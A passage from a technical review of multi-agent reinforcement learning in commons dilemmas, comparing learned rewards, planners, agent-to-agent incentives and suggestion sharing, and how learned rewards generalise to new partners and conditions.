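$$r_{i,t}=w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; \rho(\tau).$$

The weights are normalised so that the shares add up to the group's score. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses attention networks for a similar split. In a social dilemma, though, preserving the total doesn't guarantee good incentives. Suppose the score in the toy commons is the total harvest and each agent's weight is its share of the apples. The lone grabber then receives 2.75 of the 4.5 apples' worth of reward, which is exactly its individual reward, so the dilemma returns. Equal weights would remove the dilemma, but without working out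 which agents deserve the credit.

### What a ranking loses and what it protects

The lost magnitudes matter most when a policy is risky. Suppose a cautious policy always scores 0.6, while a bold one scores 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The cautious policy has the higher average score, 0.6 to 0.55. But the ranking only places 0.9 above 0.6 and 0.6 above 0.2. Learned totals of 3, 2 and 0 fit this order and give the cautious policy the higher average, 2 to 1.5. Totals of 5, 2 and 1 also fit, but they put the bold policy ahead, 3 to 2. A large part of what a designer of a commons needs to decide is how much risk of collapse is worth taking, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to settle that.

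Score-based margins keep some of this information, though the winning hybrid probably didn't use them. MARP's weights keep less, because they don't specify how far apart the network's predicted totals should be. *Dueling RL* (2021) makes the related point that learning only from comparisons adds a difficulty that doesn't arise when each trajectory has its own feedback.

Rankings have a technical advantage over regression when the designer trusts only the order of the scores. A positive score, its square and its logarithm all rank episodes the same way, so the designer does not have to choose between them, whereas regression would produce a different reward for each. Rankings can also help when the reward is a sum over steps but the score is not. For example, if the score is a product of one positive factor per step, a sum of per-step rewards cannot generally reproduce it, but the sum of the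 factors' logarithms ranks every episode correctly. A designer who recognised this could take the logarithm of the score first and use regression. For a complicated score such as resilience, it is much harder to see which transformation would work, if any.

Neither study tested whether this advantage outweighs the lost magnitudes. Caftory and colleagues compared MARP with PPO and DQN agents trained on the individual reward, but reported no run, even in their appendices, that optimised a social metric directly. Efficiency would have been especially easy to optimise directly, by training the same PPO agents on a team reward. This might well have worked, since sharing rewards was enough for Willis and colleagues' PPO agents.

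None of the baselines that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues report had access to the resilience score either. Their main text describes the supplement's contents but mentions no run that trained agents directly on the score. A fair test would give three groups of PPO agents the same amount of information, 500 scored episodes. One group would receive the score as a reward at the end of each episode, another a reward fitted to the scores by regression, and the third a reward learned from ranking the episodes. Until someone runs this test, the studies support learned rewards over individual ones, but they don't show that learning from rankings is better than using the score directly.

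### A planner trained on measured welfare

Direct optimisation has worked in a commons with human players. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to maximise the total money that players took home. The planner decided only how much of a common pool each player received, and did not change the players' own motives.

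Four people played at a time. In each round the planner gave them money from the pool, and each player chose how much to return and how much to keep. Returned money grew before it went back into the pool, which could hold at most 200 units. If the players kept too much, the pool ran dry and the game ended. Koster and colleagues compared the planner with a family of simple rules:

$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}} .$$

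Here $e_{i,t}$ is player *i*'s allocation, $R_t$ is the pool and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player returned in the previous round. With *w* = 1, everyone gets an equal share, so a player can keep everything and rely on the others. With *w* = 0, allocations are proportional to past returns, so a player who returns little gets little, has less to return next time, and can end up with nothing.

An untrained planner would have needed a great many games with real people. Koster and colleagues instead recorded several hundred games under different values of *w* and trained neural networks to imitate the players. The planner learned on these virtual players, and only then faced real ones. In the main experiment, 160 new groups played for 40 rounds, 40 groups under each method:

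| Allocation | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Gini coefficient of players' total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | Just over 0.2 |

Only slightly more games lasted under the planner than under the proportional rule, but more than half of the planner's surviving games ended with all four players still active, while no proportional game did. Players also earned about 150% more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule. The low Gini coefficients of the first two rules are not a sign of success, because nobody earned much under them.

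The planner had learned to adjust its generosity to how full the pool was. It often cut off players who returned too little, but only briefly, so they could recover. Nobody had rewarded it for equality. Among games that lasted to the end, the games with higher earnings were also more equal.

This is good evidence for the objection, but the conditions were favourable. The welfare measure was a sum of money that grew every round, so the planner did not have to wait for a final score. There was only one learner, so there was no credit to divide among agents. The virtual players behaved almost exactly like the real ones. A planner has a harder task when the players keep learning too. Caftory and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a 2022 system in which a planner learned tax schedules while simulated workers learned to earn money under them. The planner improved the trade-off between equality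 and productivity, but the workers learned to game the taxes.

### Agents that learn to pay one another

A planner needs authority over the resource. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for a solution in which no agent has that authority and each pursues only its own return. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives every agent a second network that sets how much reward the agent sends to each of the others.

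The toy commons shows why an agent might want to do this. When one of two agents takes a second apple, it gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.75, so any payment for restraint between those two amounts leaves both better off. In a group of ten, the taker gains 0.85 and each of the others loses only 0.15, so no single agent would benefit from paying enough to prevent it. At least six would have to contribute, which is itself a collective action problem.

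Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering useful payments, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually many episodes later. LIO gets around this by calculating how the payment affects the learning itself. All the agents play an episode, and each recipient *j* updates its policy parameters $\theta^j$ using both its own reward and the payments it received:

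$$\hat\theta^j=\theta^j+\beta\sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\;G^j_t .$$

$G^j_t$ is the discounted total of rewards and payments from step *t* onwards, and β is the learning rate. The agents then play another episode with their updated policies. Each payer *i* checks how much environmental reward it now earns, written $J^i$, and adjusts its payment parameters $\eta^i$ along the gradient

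$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i .$$

For each recipient, the formula multiplies the effect of a small change in payment on the recipient's learned policy by the effect of that policy change on the payer's return. A separate term penalises the payer for the amounts it sends, which discourages waste.

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also tested the method in the Escape Room, where one agent earns 10 for leaving through a door. The door opens only if other agents pull a lever, and they lose 1 each for doing so. LIO agents consistently found the best joint outcome, while standard learners did not. In Cleanup, LIO agents came close to the best division of labour between cleaning and eating.

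None of the three test games was Harvest, where incentives would be harder to target. An agent sets the incentives it gives based on its own observations and the others' actions, but it may not see the apple that another agent has left unpicked. In its ideal form, LIO also needs the other agents' policy parameters and gradients. A decentralised version estimates these if the agent can observe or infer the others' observations, actions and rewards. Later work explores other ways for agents to incentivise one another, including sanctions and mutual acknowledgements, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) examines incentives when the rewards themselves change.

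### Suggestions instead of rewards

People may not want to reveal what they earn or value. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) gives the example of a power grid on which everyone's bills rise if they all use electricity at once. Households could coordinate by sharing their preferences and routines, but these are private. In suggestion sharing, each agent tells the others only what it would like them to do.

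Each agent learns its own policy and a policy to suggest to each of the others, chosen to improve its own return. It sends these suggestions as action probabilities. When it updates its own policy, it weighs its return against how far its behaviour departs from what the others suggested. In the toy commons, each agent would like to take two apples and would suggest that the other take one. If the penalty for departing from the suggestion exceeds the 0.25 gained by grabbing, both hold back. The method relies on each agent being better off when the others cooperate, whether or not it cooperates itself, which is true here.

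Jin and colleagues derive this procedure from a lower bound on the group's total return. The bound subtracts a penalty for changing the joint policy, multiplied by a constant containing the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 39,600, so the bound guarantees improvement only for very small policy changes and is more a motivation for the method than a practical guarantee. In experiments that included social dilemmas, the method was competitive with methods that share values or policies and with methods that add hand-designed rewards.

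Jin and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions still reveal something about an agent's goals. The method also works only if the agents follow it. An agent that maximises only its own return would send suggestions and ignore the ones it received.

### What each method asks for

| Method | What it needs to know | Who has to take part | When the incentive is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as reward | The score of every training episode | A designer who controls all the agents' rewards | Before training |
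| Return decomposition | Scores for a sample of episodes | The same designer | Before or during training |
| Learning from rankings | The order of a sample of episodes | The same designer | Before training for Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, during it for MARP |
| Learned planner | The state of the pool, past contributions and a model of the players | Whoever controls the resource | The rule before play, the allocations every round |
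| Learning to Incentivize Others | What the others see, do and earn, or good estimates | Agents that can send and receive payments | Throughout learning |
| Suggestion sharing | The others' suggestions | Agents that all take suggestions into account | Throughout learning |

If the agents belong to different owners, as fishing boats do, there may be no designer who can set all their rewards. A learned reward then has the same problem as a direct score, because each owner would do better by giving their own boat a selfish reward while the others kept the collective one. Payments or a planner that controls access would suit that situation better.

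### When nobody can write the formula

Rankings have a clear advantage when people can tell which of two outcomes is better but can't say exactly why. Villagers might agree that one season went better than another without being able to put numbers on fairness, security and the state of the pasture. Without those numbers, researchers have no score to optimise or regress. Caftory and colleagues present their formula-based rankings as a controlled test for such cases. They warn that the test greatly simplifies the problem, since human feedback is noisy, inconsistent and dependent on context.

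*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones. However, sorting 500 episodes takes around 4,000 comparisons, or about 67 hours at a minute each, while rating every episode once would take just over eight hours. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses such ratings by drawing one episode from each class, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", and treating them as a small ranking. Five classes of 100 episodes would yield ten billion of these rankings, but none would rank episodes within the same class.

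People can also disagree in ways that no reward can reproduce. If three judges rank episodes as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of total rewards satisfies all three preferences. A formula avoids such a cycle only because its author has already decided how to weigh the judges' different concerns.

Before their common-pool study, Koster and colleagues trained a planner to maximise people's votes for how it allocated money in a public goods game. The players voted on allocation policies rather than ranking recorded episodes. The pool also had a fixed size, so the experiment couldn't show whether votes would protect a resource that people can exhaust. In the common-pool study, the researchers replaced votes with measured earnings, partly because they wanted to maximise the group's actual long-term welfare.

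In the later study, Koster and colleagues examined what the planner had learned and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players. The rule performed about as well as the planner, but the players liked it better, which earnings alone would not have shown.

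## Does a learned reward hold up with new partners and new conditions?

Agents trained in one simulated commons may later meet unfamiliar partners or a resource that regrows more slowly. Researchers can test how well a learned reward copes with such changes in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others:

| What stays the same | What changes | Example from the 2026 studies |
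|---|---|---|
| The trained agents | The conditions or the partners | Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' test with three disruptions |
| The learned reward | The agents, which train on it from scratch in a changed game or with other partners | None reported |
| The method | Everything else, including the ranked episodes and the reward fitted to them | Their test on the 16 × 16 grid |

The missing test, of whether the reward itself carries over, matters most to a designer who hopes to rank episodes once and reuse the reward. The designer could keep the trained agents' policies and discard the reward if only those agents cope with change. But if only the method carries over, someone has to rank new episodes for every new fishery.

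*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents reuse as an advantage of inferring a reward over copying behaviour, since even a small change in the environment can alter how agents interact. Its experiments reuse an inferred reward in grid games changed so that one move succeeds only half the time or an obstacle blocks the way.

### Why a reward can fit one group and fail in another

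New partners can be a harder test of a learned reward than new terrain. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred each player's reward separately while holding the other players' recorded behaviour fixed. A reward inferred this way can fit everything the player did and still mispredict what the player would do against different players.

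Their simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 1 and −1. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if both go straight they crash and get −10 each. Fu and colleagues gave their method a single pattern of play, in which the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight. It inferred these rewards, which ignore what the other driver does:

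| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Second driver | −0.233 | 0.267 |

Drivers trained on these rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly. But the first driver would also swerve when its partner swerves, missing a point, and two drivers with the second driver's reward would crash.

Fu and colleagues then measured the cost in a simulated first-price auction. Four bidders valued an item at 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 on average. After inferring the first bidder's reward, the researchers lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1 and let everyone adapt. The first bidder's average payoffs were:

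| Basis for the first bidder's strategy | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Reward inferred with a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Reward inferred as a single valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Copy of the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

With the new rivals, the neural-network reward earned 79% as much as the true reward, and on average slightly less than copying the old strategy. It earned 87% with the original rivals, so the change of rivals explains only part of the shortfall. The single-valuation reward earned about 99%.

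That restriction is one of their two remedies. The researcher narrows the set of possible rewards until the recorded behaviour fits only one of them. The other remedy, which they proposed but did not test, is to record the same player against many different opponents. They call a reward player-agnostic if, for every policy $\pi_{-i}$ the others might follow, the best total player *i* can get under the inferred reward $\hat R_i$ is close to the best under the true reward $R_i$:

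$$\left|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\right|<\varepsilon .$$

This standard is too weak for deciding whether a reward can be reused, because it compares the best totals and not the policies that achieve them. A reward that swapped the values of a good action and a bad one would still meet it.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) studied games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, such as rangers who plan patrols and poachers who react to them. They proved that in some of these games, if the leader only watches the follower respond to one fixed policy, no algorithm can guarantee with a probability above one half that the leader's loss falls below a certain fixed amount, however many observations the leader collects.

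A follower with four actions reveals only how much it prefers each of three actions to the fourth. That gives three equations, which cannot determine a reward with six unknown weights. Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader vary its policy, choosing the policies that will draw the most informative responses from the follower. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after *K* interactions, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

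A reward fitted to a ranking has the same weakness as the rewards in these results, which were inferred from players' behaviour. If every agent in the ranked episodes moves at random, the episodes don't show whether an agent with a skilled, greedy partner should hold back or drive that partner away.

Narrowing the set of rewards is also riskier in a commons than in the auction, where it worked because each bidder's reward depended on a single valuation. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues narrow the set by using six hand-made features, but nobody knows whether a good reward for the commons can be built from them. Encouragingly, the reward they fitted to random agents still improved the behaviour of trained ones, so it worked despite one large change in how the agents behave, although both agents changed together.

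### How agents exploit a learned reward

A learned reward is most reliable in situations similar to those in the ranked episodes. But training steers agents toward whatever earns the highest learned reward, including states that no ranked episode contained. If the reward is far too high in some of those states, a good learning algorithm is likely to find them.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied single-agent tasks and found that optimising a misidentified reward drove the policy away from the data used to fit the reward. The policy ended with a high learned reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features, errors in the preferences, and observations that showed only part of the state made misidentification worse.

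MARP has at least two of these problems, because its agents see only their surroundings and Local-Trajectory sometimes labels a greedy agent's trajectory as the better one. Whether these problems do as much harm with several agents is unknown.

An irrelevant feature can mislead a learner when it accompanies success in the training data. In the single-agent video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, and the mistake is visible only when the coin is somewhere else. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the equivalent mistake in a learned reward "reward confusion".

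Here is how it could happen in a commons. Suppose the learned reward counts the apples in the 3 × 3 block of squares around each agent, on an 8 × 8 grid. Agents that move at random end up everywhere equally often, so the count follows the total stock:

| Apples on the map | Average count around a random agent | Highest possible count |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 9 | 1.27 | 9 |

In the ranked episodes, a higher count reliably means a fuller map. But trained agents can choose where to stand, and if they stay in the thickest cluster, they get the highest possible reward whether the map has 16 apples or 9. The reward used by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also includes the total number of apples, which partly protects against this failure.

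Their reward stays fixed once they have fitted it to the random episodes, so nothing corrects it if the trained agents find a loophole. MARP is safer in this respect because its network keeps learning from the agents' latest episodes. If the agents exploit an error, the social metric should fall, and the new rankings should then lower the learned reward for that behaviour. This protection ends when the designer stops updating the network. With either method, the designer can check for exploitation by plotting the learned reward and the social metric together during training. If the learned reward keeps rising while the social metric falls, the agents are exploiting the reward.

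### The same agents in a changed world

Withstanding one kind of disruption is weak evidence that a policy will withstand another. In over 82,620 experiments with cooperative agents, Li and colleagues found that robustness and resilience did not carry over between types of uncertainty, or from the whole group to a single agent. For example, policies that withstood random errors in every agent's actions could fail when only one agent's observations were noisy. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested three disruptions, an unusually varied set for a small study, but none affected what the agents saw.

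Li and colleagues also substantially improved cooperation, robustness and resilience by tuning only the settings of the learning algorithms. Some standard techniques, such as having agents share one network's parameters, could reduce robustness, while stopping training early consistently helped. So when two groups of agents with different rewards differ in resilience, unequal tuning may be part of the reason.

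Agents may also keep learning after the world changes. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, which reached its final published form in 2025, tested whether communication helps them recover. They define a group's resilience as the fraction of its earlier performance that it keeps, on average, after a random change of limited size:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(M')\mid \delta(M,M')\le K\right]\ \ge\ C_K\,U(M).$$

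*U* is the group's total reward, *M* and *M′* are the original and changed worlds, δ measures the distance between them, and $C_K$ is the guaranteed fraction. As with cooperative resilience, a group that does nothing useful in either world can look perfectly resilient, as Shraga and colleagues acknowledge.

In Harvest, they changed the game partway through training, for example by removing apples, and let the agents go on learning. They repeated each experiment eight times:

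| Communication | Kept after a small change (*K* = 50) | Medium (150) | Large (200) | Group reward before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 128 |
| Messages that influence others' actions | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 133 |
| Sharing surprising experiences | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 169 |
| Signals that reduce the group's surprise | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 187 |
| Signals that reduce the sender's own surprise | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 132 |

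Groups that communicated kept more of their reward than silent groups did, for every form of communication and every size of change. After a large change, they kept 33% to 38%, compared with 25% for silent groups. With eight runs and standard deviations of about 0.12, each gap is only one to two standard errors, so the consistent direction of the gaps is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The effect was larger in Cleanup, where silent groups kept 6% after a large change and the best communicating groups kept 27%.

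Part of the benefit may come simply from extra information, since each agent also learns from others' surprising experiences. The experiment also did not involve rewards learned from rankings. It does suggest that designers can make a group more resilient without changing what the agents value, though even the best groups in Harvest lost more than 60% of their reward after a large change.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

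The random partner in Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' three-disruption test was clumsy rather than greedy. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) sets a much harder test. Agents train on a game with one another, then play it with unfamiliar bots and cannot learn during the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the same rule. The trained agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. In a third kind, the "universalization" test, copies of one agent fill every place to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

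The 2021 version had 21 games and more than 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms for a billion steps per agent, along with prosocial versions that shared their rewards, in effect giving them a team reward. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones. In two of the games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions during training, but with unfamiliar bots they scored closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

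Two results favoured the team reward. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random ones. The bots, which stand in for the other people or machines that agents might meet, generally earned more alongside prosocial agents. If the aim is to benefit everyone who uses a resource, the trained agents' average return is an incomplete measure.

The suite's versions of Commons Harvest show that no fixed degree of restraint suits every group. In one version, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so it takes two agents to guard a room. When twelve trained agents join four reliable bots, the best plan is to share a room and harvest it slowly, but Leibo and colleagues consider it best to pick apples as fast as possible when four trained agents join twelve bots that overharvest and attack. An agent that had learned only restraint would do badly in that second group,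 however well its reward reflected the group's welfare during training.

Melting Pot also penalises a fixed division of labour, because it draws each test agent independently from the trained group and can pick the same one twice. This would be a hard test for the hybrid agents of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, one of which roamed widely while the other stayed near the right edge. Two copies of the edge agent might leave much of the tree unharvested, and two copies of the roaming agent might compete for the same apples.

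### A selfish newcomer

In the toy commons, a selfish newcomer can exploit an agent trained on the team reward. The newcomer ends with 2.75 and the restrained agent with 1.75. The restrained agent would get more by grabbing too, but the group's total would fall. Holding back therefore still earns it a higher team reward, and the newcomer never has a reason to change.

Larger groups can absorb some selfish members. With ten agents, twenty apples and the same regrowth factor of 1.5, the payoffs are:

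| Selfish agents | Each restrained agent gets | Each selfish agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | – |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.90 |
| 10 | – | 2.00 |

With up to three selfish agents in the group, the restrained agents do better than they would if everyone were selfish, but with four or more they do worse. A selfish agent always gets exactly one more apple than a restrained agent in the same group.

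In the commons game, a restrained agent could tag the newcomer, which would protect the apples and might therefore raise a collective reward. The agent is unlikely to learn this if it has trained only with restrained partners. Including some selfish agents in both the ranked episodes and the later training would help, but the ranking must then not penalise the group for the tagged agent's small harvest.

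### Who would adopt the collective reward?

When agents have different owners, the choice of reward is itself a social dilemma. With ten owners, each earns 0.85 more by installing the selfish reward, whatever the other nine choose. A better-learned collective reward would not change this, because the incentive comes from how the apples are divided.

A conditional agreement could change it. Suppose the owners who sign up all switch to the selfish reward if too few remain:

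| Rule | Owners who sign | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 2.00 | 20 |
| Holds with at least seven signers | 7 | 2.05 | 3.05 | 23.5 |
| Holds only if all ten sign | 10 | 2.50 | – | 25 |

Under the seven-signer rule, when exactly seven owners have signed, none of them gains by leaving, because the agreement would collapse and the leaver's payoff would drop from 2.05 to 2. But an eighth signer would gain by leaving, so three owners can be expected to stay out. The all-or-nothing rule gives the best result, but a single owner who refuses, out of spite or by mistake, leaves every other owner half an apple worse off.

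Both rules require owners to check which rewards the others have installed. A published formula, such as a fixed mixture of individual and team reward, is easier to check than a neural network. Without access to the rewards, owners could only watch the agents' behavior, and a selfish agent may appear restrained until the other owners have signed.

Owners would also help decide what the collective reward is, and could try to skew it in their own favor. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that infers a single reward from demonstrations by two people who want different things. Each person may gain by misrepresenting their preferences, and the best way to do so depends on what the other person wants. Boat owners who ranked fishing seasons could do the same, for instance by ranking their own boat's best seasons above those in which the stock recovered.
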